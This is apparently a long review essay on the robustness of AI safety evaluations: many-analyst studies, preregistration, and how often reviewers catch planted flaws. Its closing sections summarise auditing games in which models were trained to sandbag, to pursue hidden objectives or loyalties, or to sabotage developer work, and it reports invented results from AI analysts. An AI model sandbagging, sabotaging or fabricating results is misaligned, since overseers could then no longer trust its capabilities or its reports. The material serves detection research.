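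Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. The survey had six measures of support, in areas as different as housing and unemployment, and the organisers supplied two measures of immigration. A team that finds an effect on one measure of support doesn't contradict a team that finds none on another. In their *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answered that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers start with a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

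The study is good evidence that analysts give widely varying answers to a loose question, but weaker evidence that they would disagree about a precise one. "Does this model scheme?" is at least as loose as the question about immigration. Agreement can also be fairly high. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, which concerns a way to measure brain activity with light, at least 80% of 38 teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about one dataset.

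### A hundred published studies

Organisers of these projects may have picked data that were likely to cause disagreement. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and many colleagues (2026) avoided this by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They took one claim from each study and recruited at least five analysts per claim to reanalyse the original data. A total of 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

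Each analyst had to decide whether the data supported the claim, using any methods they liked. They also had to produce a single estimate that the organisers could compare with the published one, sometimes with instructions about which data to use. Where they could, the organisers converted the estimates to Cohen's d, a scale on which 1 means that the averages of two groups differ by one standard deviation.

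| Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Estimates within 0.05 of the original effect size | 34% of 396 |
| Estimates within 0.20 of the original effect size | 57% of 396 |
| Claims that every reanalyst upheld | 34 of 100 |
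| Claims that more than half upheld | 80 of 100 |

The two figures of 34 match by coincidence, since one counts estimates and the other counts claims. The number of claims upheld unanimously also depends on how many analysts checked each one. If every analyst had a 74% chance of upholding any claim, all five would uphold it only about 22% of the time. The actual share was higher, so some claims must be more likely to be upheld than others. With 20 analysts per claim instead of five, fewer than 34 claims would probably have been upheld by all of them.

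The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, averaging 0.49 compared with 0.73 in the original studies. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that gave large effects, or the reanalysts may have favoured ones that gave small effects. Claims based on experiments held up better than claims based on observation, perhaps because an experiment leaves the analyst fewer choices. Many AI evaluations are experiments, so this is mildly encouraging, although analysts still have to interpret what the model did.

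Analysts rated their own statistical expertise from 1 to 10, and those with higher ratings were no more likely to match the original result. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people judge their own skill poorly and most analysts rated themselves near the top of the scale. Other researchers reviewed some of the analyses, and unanimously upheld conclusions were, if anything, slightly more common among those they rated medium quality than among those they rated high quality. Poor work therefore doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

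Mistakes may explain some of the differences between analysts, though. The reviewers read descriptions of the analyses and did not check the code. When Breznau and colleagues checked their teams' code, they found errors, and some teams' results and conclusions changed.

Analysts could read the original paper, which may have drawn them towards its method and made agreement look higher, while some may have wanted to find something new, which would make agreement look lower. Aczel and colleagues also left out studies whose data they couldn't get or whose results had already failed a check with the original method, and those studies may well be less robust. They object to reporting one analysis as if it were the only one the data allowed, but they don't think readers should reject the reanalysed studies.

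### Adding analysts to the error bars

An ordinary confidence interval covers the luck of the sample and ignores the choice of analysis. Holzmeister and colleagues add the two together as variances. If nothing else varies, the total uncertainty is:

total = √(σ² + τ²)

Here σ is the standard error from sampling, and τ is the standard deviation of the results that different reasonable analysts would get.

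Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's 50% time horizon is estimated at 8 hours. Horizons grow by multiplication, so the uncertainty is easier to measure in doublings. If the standard error from the limited number of tasks is half a doubling, the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98 doublings in each direction, from about 4 to 16 hours.

Five teams then analyse the same results but disagree about which curve to fit, which tasks to discard and how to score runs in which the model cheated. Three teams get 8 hours, one gets 4 and one gets 16. Their distances from the average are 0, 0, 0, −1 and +1 doublings, so τ is √(2/4), or 0.71. The total is √(0.5² + 0.71²), or 0.87 doublings, and the interval widens to between 2.5 and 26 hours.

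That interval is right for a reader who has seen only one team's answer. Averaging all five answers divides the between-analyst variance by five and narrows the interval to about 3.6 to 18 hours. More teams would narrow it further, but never make it narrower than the original 4 to 16 hours, because they would all use the same tasks. Five teams also give only a rough estimate of how much analysts disagree. By the standard formula, the true τ could be anything from about 0.4 to 2 doublings.

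Analysts disagreed more in the real studies that Holzmeister and colleagues reviewed than in this example. Across five hypotheses, accounting for differences between analysts multiplied the standard error by between 1.7 and 12.7, with a median of 4.1. The highest figure came from the red-card study and fell to 2.7 without two outlying analyses. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that doubling the standard error would be a conservative reading of the evidence, but they consider it too early to recommend any fixed multiplier.

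### Choices made before the data exist

Analysts who use the same dataset inherit its errors. If METR's human completion times were too long, all five teams in the example would be working from the same wrong times, and their agreement would not reveal the problem. Holzmeister and colleagues therefore treat study design as a separate source of variance. In the few experiments that isolated it, design multiplied the standard error by a median of 3.4, while drawing participants from different populations had little effect.

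The design of an AI evaluation includes all the software around the model. Part of that software is the scaffold, the program that operates an AI agent and gives it instructions and tools. In a newsletter post, Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing only the scaffold can shift scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The difference was up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Those are older models, and Epoch AI notes that scaffolds matter most for weaker ones.

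The prompt mattered less on a simpler test, GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and sampling settings. With so few questions, chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

The company that hosts the model can also affect its score. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and gpt-oss performed equally well at all three levels of reasoning effort through one host because the setting never reached the model. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on another benchmark varied by 23 percentage points depending on how testers connected to it. Faults like these mostly lower scores, as weak elicitation does, and 50 analysts reading the same transcripts might all miss them. Evaluators have to run the test again with a different set-up to measure this variation.

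### AI models as the analysts

Many-analysts studies take a lot of labour when humans do them. One in finance took 343 researchers and about 27 years of combined work, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). AI agents can now do the same kind of study in about a day.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu ran 4,946 analyses using four AI models from 2025 and three datasets: the red-card data, an American election survey, and METR's trial of whether AI tools change how long programmers take to finish their work. Every analyst had to estimate the same quantity and state whether the data supported the hypothesis.

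They also varied the instructions. One group of analysts received neutral instructions, another read that the hypothesis was probably false, and a third read that it was probably true. A fourth group had to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and a fifth had to maximise the evidence for it by any means and leave this instruction out of the report.

For the election survey, the share of analysts who found support for the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher in the fifth group than among the sceptics. For METR's trial, it was 66 points higher. Telling analysts only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. Mentioning a hunch to an AI assistant may therefore do little harm, but repeatedly asking it to find supporting evidence can change the answer a great deal.

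A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of them, including some with invented results. It rejected 57% of the runs in the fifth group and 21% of the sceptics' runs. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, and it rejected 18% of its own model's runs, compared with 26% to 48% for the others. Sonnet's runs may have been better, or the auditor may have favoured work similar to its own.

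### Finding a fragile result, or a convenient one

Inexpensive reanalysis by AI can help critics find important gaps in a written method. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one of the 29 human teams in the red-card study and let them fill in whatever it left out. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around that team's result, so the missing details hardly mattered. An outsider could do the same with the methods section of an AI evaluation, and a wide spread of estimates would show that the published number depends on something the report leaves out.

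Gao and Xiao automated multiverse analysis. One agent lists the possible analysis choices in a published paper, a second rejects the invalid ones before any results exist, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the code. They tried this on ten papers, for $28 to $96 each. The share of analyses that matched the published result in both direction and statistical significance ranged from zero in two papers to 78% for one outcome in another. Five papers included a robustness claim that their own data didn't support.

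Gao and Xiao (2026) then applied a similar method to 324 finance papers in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*. Across 62,409 analyses, an average of 68% matched the direction of the published result, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. In 16% of the papers that claimed an effect, a single choice decided whether the claim held.

These figures don't mean that three-quarters of the claims are false. The agents usually had to rebuild the data, and they reproduced only 42% of the original estimates even with the authors' own methods. Among the claims they could reproduce, the average was 41% instead of 25%. A true effect can also lose significance when an analyst picks a noisier measure.

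The same low price makes it easy to run many analyses and publish only the one with the preferred result. In the pilot study for *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 agents each worked through three rounds for a total of $1,558, or about $3.50 per agent per round. If one reasonable analysis in ten makes a company's model look safe, the company would need ten attempts on average to find one, at a cost of about $35. Every step of the published analysis might be defensible, and an auditor who saw only that analysis would have no reason to reject it. A hostile critic could do the same to make the model look dangerous.

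Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their exact prompts, as they publish code and data, and to report the whole spread of results. That helps only if researchers are honest about how many analyses they ran. Access to the data is better protection against a company searching for a convenient analysis, because an outsider with the data can generate a few hundred analyses and see whether the published one is typical.

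### Agreement between AI analysts

A few hundred AI analyses may amount to only a few independent opinions. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated trends with the same basic statistical method, and none used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in the finance study. The wording of the task may have encouraged this. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet chose one measure, while all of those running on Claude Opus chose another. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends using models from at least two companies. It also reports that a single model can give different results when a task is repeated with identical settings, so one run is not enough.

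When the agents reviewed one another's work in writing, the spread of their estimates stayed almost unchanged. After they saw the five top-rated reports, the spread within some groups fell by 80% to 99%, but mostly because the agents copied. On one question about trading volume, 87% of the agents who had measured it in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those who had counted shares switched to dollars. Evaluators should give very little weight to agreement that AI analysts reach after reading each other's work.

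A list of choices drawn up in advance can miss important ones. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their AI analysts' work did not fit their fixed list of choices, and that one unlisted decision was enough to change a conclusion.

### What a study of safety transcripts would need

None of the human studies described here used transcripts from AI safety tests. Bertran and colleagues came closest by using data from METR's trial, but that trial measured how fast programmers worked, and the analysts were AI models. The dispute over wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam was a rough equivalent with human analysts, but it involved only two teams.

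A proper study would need the complete transcripts, including the model's reasoning and tool use. Companies would have to remove dangerous details and private data first, and analysts would probably have to sign confidentiality agreements. Aczel and colleagues recommend multiverse analysis for data that can't be shared, so a company that refused to release transcripts could at least run one itself and publish every result.

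The two tasks from Aczel and colleagues would suit transcripts well. Each analyst could first decide whether the transcripts support the builder's claim, such as that the model does not sabotage its work. They could then count the sabotage attempts using a definition the organisers supply. If analysts agree on the count but not on the claim, they disagree about what sabotage means or how much of it is acceptable. If they can't agree on the count, the definition is too vague or the transcripts are hard to read. Unlike Aczel and colleagues, the organisers should hide the builder's conclusion from the analysts. This is easy to do because the question makes sense without it.

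Reading the transcripts would take longer than running the statistics. At ten minutes per transcript, 300 transcripts would take each analyst 50 hours, or 1,000 hours for 20 analysts. Aczel and colleagues paid a flat fee of $100 per reanalysis, which would be far too little for this much work. Of their 1,141 volunteers, 459 submitted work on time, so an organiser who wants 20 finished analyses would probably need to recruit about 50 people. Breznau and colleagues promised co-authorship to every researcher who finished, whatever they found, which removes one reason to look for a striking result.

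Analysts will want AI help with that much reading. The organisers could allow it if analysts used models from different companies and disclosed their prompts, but some should read without it in case the models all overlook the same thing.

The organisers should also compare the analysts' estimates with the builder's threshold for release, which was 9% in the earlier example. Suppose 20 analysts read transcripts of ordinary tasks and their estimates of how often the model cheated run from 2% to 7%. They disagree by more than a factor of three, but the builder can release the model whoever is right. If the estimates run from 2% to 15%, the decision depends on whose definition of cheating the builder uses, and the builder and the critic should settle that before running more tests.

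## Should critics see the design before the results exist?

METR criticised Anthropic's employee survey after the answers were in. The survey had no option for very small chances, and Anthropic could no longer add one without running the survey again. A critic who had seen the questionnaire beforehand could have pointed out the problem while it was still easy to fix.

Some scientific journals invite criticism of a study's design before the results exist, in a format called a registered report. At stage 1, researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes, and if the editor is satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, which is called in-principle acceptance. After that, researchers can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval. At stage 2, they add their results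 and any exploratory analyses, and reviewers check that they followed the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), the journal Cortex launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals have adopted it.

Preregistration only requires researchers to put a dated plan in a registry, and nobody has to read it. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that some people also use the word for plans that reviewers have approved, which causes confusion. Differences between the plan and the final paper are easier to miss when no reviewer has read both. Preregistration also comes with no promise to publish, so researchers still have a reason to hope for a striking result.

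### Do registered reports produce better research?

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

Unpublished studies alone probably can't explain such a large gap. If researchers who write ordinary papers test equally sound hypotheses, 44 of every 100 studies would give a positive result. For 96% of published results to be positive, journals would have to publish all 44 of those studies and only about two of the other 56. Some researchers are probably also adjusting their analyses until they get a positive result. Scheel and colleagues think registered reports plausibly reduce both problems. But researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses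 they doubt, such as a famous finding they want to recheck, and that would lower the share of positive results even if early review did nothing.

Negative results aren't in themselves a sign of quality. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) looked at quality more directly by asking 353 researchers to compare registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes the design, which covered 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. In half of the pairs, both papers came from the same lead or corresponding author or the same journal. The researchers rated each paper on 19 criteria, eight of them before they knew the results. Registered reports scored much higher on the rigour of their methods and analysis and on overall quality. The two kinds of paper did not differ in novelty or creativity,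 and ordinary papers did not score higher on any criterion.

The reviewers did not know which papers were registered reports, according to *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine*, although some may have guessed from the way the papers described their plans. A bigger problem is that researchers chose the format themselves. The Center for Open Science, the authors' own organisation, describes the study as observational in *initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). Careful researchers may be more likely to write registered reports, and a given researcher may save the format for better-planned projects.

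Only random assignment could separate the effect of the format from the effect of who uses it. *scientific reform*, a page by researchers in Eindhoven, describes assigning scientists to different formats and following their theories until it was clear which survived, but concludes that this isn't feasible. Nosek (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, proposed a randomised trial of registered reports. Without trial results, the argument for early review depends less on these numbers than on the reasoning that reviewers can't favour a design because they like its results if there aren't any results yet.

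### The Protzko retraction

Preregistration did not prevent serious problems in a paper that recommended it. In *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported that four laboratories tried to replicate 16 new findings and that 86% of the replications succeeded. They credited rigorous practices such as large samples and preregistration. The director of the Center for Open Science was a coauthor, and the team stated in the paper that they had preregistered their analyses.

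After examining what the team had registered, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that it had not preregistered the analyses of replicability, and that replicability wasn't the original subject. The project had set out to test whether merely investigating a phenomenon makes the effect shrink. *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) quotes another of their objections, that an observational study could not show that the rigorous practices had caused the high replication rate. Showing that would have required a comparison with laboratories that didn't use them.

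Nature Human Behaviour investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in 2024. The retraction notice cited misstated hypotheses, missing preregistration, incomplete reporting, and measures and analyses selected "with knowledge of the data". The computer scientist Jessica Hullman reviewed the case for the journal, as she describes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). The paper claimed that the pilot studies were preregistered, but Hullman could find only a handful of those plans.

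Tal Yarkoni and Malte Elson reviewed the work before publication and complained about missing details of the pilots. They had found part of the problem years earlier, but the paper was still published. Comments below Hullman's post indicate that the authors disputed some of the objections and that the editors left them free to submit a new paper.

The registered documents let outsiders check the claim, but only after the journal had published the paper, and the checking depended on volunteers. In a registered report, reviewers would have compared the paper with the plan at stage 2, before publication, and noticed that a study of shrinking effects had become a study of replicability. The paper might still have included the new analysis, labelled as exploratory.

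### What an AI developer would fix in advance

AI developers could register safety evaluations in a similar way, with outside critics as the stage 1 reviewers. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. With invented numbers, the plan might look like this:

| What to fix | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 tasks that outside experts have checked | Dropping tasks because of how the model did on them |
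| Elicitation budget | Three engineers for two weeks, using 50 separate practice tasks | Giving up early on a model that looks safe |
| Threshold | Crossed if the top of the 95% interval for the success rate is above 50% | Moving the threshold after seeing the score |
| Stopping rule | One attempt per task, with reruns only for recorded technical faults | Repeating the test until the score looks good |
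| Action if crossed | No release until new safeguards pass a separate test | Deciding afterwards that the threshold didn't matter |

The wording of the threshold can decide whether a model crosses it. If the model solves 88 of the 200 tasks, its success rate is 44% and the interval runs from about 37% to 51%. The model crosses the threshold in the table, which uses the interval, but it would not cross one that compared the 44% itself with 50%. Both rules are defensible, so the developer should pick one before seeing the score, to avoid choosing whichever rule gives the result it prefers.

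The stopping rule matters just as much. Under the laxer threshold of 50%, a model with a true success rate of 52% would still be cleared about 26% of the time. If the developer ran the test three times independently and reported only the lowest score, that chance would rise to about 60%.

Elicitation is the hardest part of the design to fix in advance, because the best prompts depend on the model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes a sensible compromise. Before it gets access to a model, AISI writes down its tasks, baselines, scoring and planned analysis, and drafts the report, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make. Research directors and external advisers review the plan, which covers the elicitation procedure but leaves the final prompts and settings open. AISI also tunes its prompts on different tasks from the ones it scores,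 so that tuning doesn't inflate the result.

AISI calls this preregistration, although the review makes it closer to stage 1 of a registered report. Readers would need both the plan and the final report to know what had changed. In 2024 AISI was also still working towards defining in advance which results would cross a threshold, so its plans lacked the item that matters most for a release decision.

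A journal's promise to publish has no obvious equivalent in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. A developer could instead agree before testing starts to let the evaluator publish whatever it finds, except for agreed kinds of secret information. The commitment would have to be firm, because a developer has the most reason to withdraw permission when the results are bad.

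### Thresholds that only the company has seen

OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not disclose them. The thresholds may still constrain the staff who know about them, but outsiders can't tell when OpenAI set them, whether it later changed them or how close gpt-oss came to them. OpenAI also relies on holistic judgement, so even a fixed threshold might not have determined its conclusion.

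METR would prefer that developers publish their thresholds and not update them for each new model. It recognises that this is difficult when a developer adds new tests, so as a compromise it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly but show each update to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses it.

Developers have decent reasons to keep other details private. For example, a detailed description of a test scenario could end up in training data and help later models recognise the test. A developer could instead publish a hash of its plan, a short string calculated from the text that changes if anybody edits a word. An auditor who later receives the plan can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text is the same. The developer could still publish hashes of several plans and reveal only the most convenient one, so it would be safer to give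 an outside reviewer the full plan at the start.

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for AI evaluations that allows private or public registration and requires a final report explaining any deviations from the plan. They point out that review can also hinder a dishonest evaluator who runs the whole study first and then registers it as a plan. If reviewers ask for even a minor change to the design, the finished study no longer matches it, and the evaluator has to run the study again.

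### Early attempts in AI

Few AI evaluators seem to preregister their plans publicly. *Reproducibility* (2025) states that AI research venues do not require it. *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, a funding proposal for a tool that would make preregistered plans checkable, cites a survey of 635 benchmarks in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), where the preregistration field was filled in for none of them. Some evaluators may have had plans that nobody recorded there, but if preregistration were common, the field would have been filled in for at least a few benchmarks.

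Official guidance may help, though it is voluntary. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, invited comments on draft guidance. According to the funding proposal, the draft compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), a preregistered audit of academic AI evaluations, lists its deviations from the plan. It reports that the plan was registered before the paper was posted, which is a weaker guarantee than registering it before seeing any data.

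AI experiments need preregistration partly because they are so cheap. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to be swayed by a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check. Vaccaro argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, in reply to researchers who had called it pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering.

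That disclosure depends on honesty. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest a way to rely on it less. Researchers register their plan and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which they can't have tried already. Thomas and colleagues tested this with 11 configurations, 20 models and two tasks with no real effect to find. In one task, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before AI-written reviews were a realistic possibility. In 17 of the 23 cases where a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the false effect did not appear on the next model. The same was true in 32 of 44 cases in the other task, which compared the calories in people's food diaries. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

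Some of the false effects were probably luck. In the food task, Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever at least 53% of about 100 answers favoured the second day, when the true figure was 50%. A hundred coin flips would give at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. New food diaries might have exposed those cases just as well as a new model did.

A developer's safety tests suit this approach well, because the developer will soon have a new model to test. It can work out the design on its current model, register that design, and then run the tests on the new model. It should register the design before testing any partly trained version of the new model, or it could adjust the design to fit results it has already seen.

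### Release schedules, saturated tests and surprises

A company with a launch date is unlikely to wait months for reviewers. But much of the design doesn't depend on the model, so outsiders can review a standing protocol once, and the developer can reuse it for later releases with a short list of changes each time. AISI prepares its plans early because it has little time once a model arrives. *Reproducibility* acknowledges that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, but the extra effort is easier to justify for a test that will inform several releases.

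However, standing protocols can go out of date quickly as models become too capable for the tests. Vaccaro's template lets researchers specify in advance what they will do if a test is too easy, such as switching to harder questions from a reserve set when accuracy exceeds 90%. Anthropic could have named its employee survey in advance as the replacement for its saturated autonomy tests, and METR could then have seen the questionnaire before anyone filled it in.

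Developers will also need to amend the design in ways nobody foresaw. They should date and explain each amendment, and show it to outsiders before the next test. A company might still raise its threshold every time a model approaches it. Outsiders could see this more easily if the company scored at least one model under both the old and new rules, as METR did with Opus 4.5 when it changed its task suite.

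Unexpected findings are harder to plan for. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) argues that developing models is too exploratory for ordinary preregistration, and mentions regular releases of new test data as an alternative. Safety testing is exploratory too. A plan for measuring hacking skill might well not have mentioned what turned out to be the most important result, that Claude could get into real organisations' systems during the test. A registered evaluation should therefore have a separate exploratory part, as registered reports do. Vaccaro recommends labelling unexpected findings as exploratory and, where they warrant it, confirming them in a new preregistered study.

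Safety decisions should hold unplanned findings to a stricter standard when they are reassuring than when they suggest danger. A well-documented sign of danger should count immediately, even if nobody planned to look for it, because a single case can show what a model is able to do. This will sometimes delay the release of a harmless model. An unplanned analysis that makes a model look safer should count only after a new test confirms it. Otherwise, a developer whose model had crossed the threshold could search the transcripts for a reassuring explanation and release the model anyway.

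## How many flaws do outside reviewers miss?

A review that finds no flaws is more reassuring when the reviewer has a higher detection rate, which is the share of real flaws the reviewer would catch. METR's final review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report listed 12 issues, but nobody knows how many there were to find, so the review's detection rate is unknown.

Suppose an evaluation has a 40% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a reviewer who never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the reviewer catches 90% of such flaws, the chance of a flaw falls to about 6%. If the reviewer catches only 30%, the chance falls only to about 32% (0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6)).

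Organisers can measure what share of flaws reviewers catch by planting flaws in a copy of a paper, test or model. They also need clean copies, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted flaw.

### What journal reviewers missed

In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues gave a made-up paper to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal, who missed most of its errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger experiment with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Every reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. In the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%.

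Training barely helped reviewers find more flaws. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and reviewers found an average of 2.71 and 3.0 flaws in the later papers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers, and found no improvement in the quality of reviews. The trials had inconsistent results and the confidence interval was fairly wide, so some kinds of training may still work.

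Favourable reviews deserve particular suspicion, because the reviewers who gave them tended to miss more errors. The error reviewers noticed most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported it, compared with under 40% of those who didn't reject it.

Adding reviewers helps less than their average detection rate suggests, because some errors are harder to see than others. If every reviewer had an independent 30% chance of catching any given error, three reviewers would together catch 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, of the errors, and ten would catch 97%. If each reviewer instead had a 55% chance of catching each error in the easier half and a 5% chance of catching each error in the harder half, the average would still be 30%, but three reviewers would catch only 53% and ten would catch 70%.

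### AI reviewers

For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They tested several models, both with a one-sentence request for a referee report and with detailed instructions. They also tested other systems, including their own reviewer, Skepthical.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
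|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Instructions made far more difference here than training did at the BMJ. Because the detection rate depends on the model, its prompt and its tools, an evaluator who changes any of them should measure it again. These models are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may well do better. The errors were also of different kinds from the BMJ's, so the results can't be compared directly with those of human reviewers.

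The systems missed some kinds of error more often than average. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 47% of the errors about what a cited paper had found, and no other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical had to open the cited papers, while the coding agent Claude Code could have opened them but never did. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%, but among the leading systems, 30% of complaints about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

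### Finding a hidden trait in a model

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden trait and another team tries to find it. This tests the methods evaluators use on models, whereas planting an error in a paper tests how well people check research. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores in ways its designers wouldn't want. Three of four teams discovered this, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only chat with the model, while the other three could also examine its weights and training data. That suggests access matters, but only one team had restricted access, so the difference could also have been skill or luck.

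In AISI's harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators examined five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on some tests. The investigators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and studying the models' internal activity. They judged one model correctly, while tossing a coin for each would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. They accused all three harmless models of sandbagging and cleared one of the sandbaggers, the only model they said they would confidently deploy.

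The reviewers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, but were not told how they had done so far. This time they caught the sandbagger they had missed and stopped suspecting one harmless model. But they wrongly cleared the sandbagger they had caught before, because they ran out of time to retrain it on the hacking tasks where it underperformed. Their final score was two out of five.

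The tools did better than the score suggests. Probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, had pointed to the missed sandbagger in the first round, but the investigators didn't trust them enough. Retraining was even more useful, because a single correct worked example was enough to bring out a sandbagger's full ability on that kind of task. Later analysis confirmed this for the missed model. But retraining sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to determine whether it was sandbagging.

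In January 2026 Anthropic tested a lighter version of its pre-release audit on five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work but had not been trained to conceal it (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). One researcher, using reports from an automated auditor, identified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but they were hard to find among roughly 2,100 transcripts, and the researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. As Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge, the test provides little evidence about models that hide their intentions or recognise an audit.

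Games with human investigators are slow, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and 58% with the best extra tool, which generated many varied prompts. Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped less, and some made the agent worse by giving it false leads. Access to a model's internals is therefore not enough if the investigator can't tell which signals matter. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a newer method that works in controlled settings but still needs to be compared with other methods in a similar test.

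### How much a small test can prove

If reviewers find 18 of 20 planted flaws, their measured detection rate is 90%. The 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so they could be missing almost a third of such flaws. Finding 180 of 200 would narrow the interval to roughly 85% to 94%. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an earlier Anthropic agent found seven of ten implanted behaviours. The same method gives an interval from 35% to 93% for that result.

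Even reviewers with a perfect score may miss flaws in later trials. If reviewers miss a proportion m of flaws, the chance that they miss none in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Reviewers who catch 20 out of 20 could therefore have a miss rate of about 15%. Supporting a claim that they miss fewer than 1% would take about 300 trials without a miss.

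The shortcut is too rough for very small samples, but the full formula still works. For Anthropic's game, in which all three saboteurs were caught, it gives a miss rate of up to 63%. These calculations assume that the flaws are independent examples of the kind that matters. Testing reviewers on twenty variations of one coding error would mostly show whether they can spot that error.

### Sabotaged safety research

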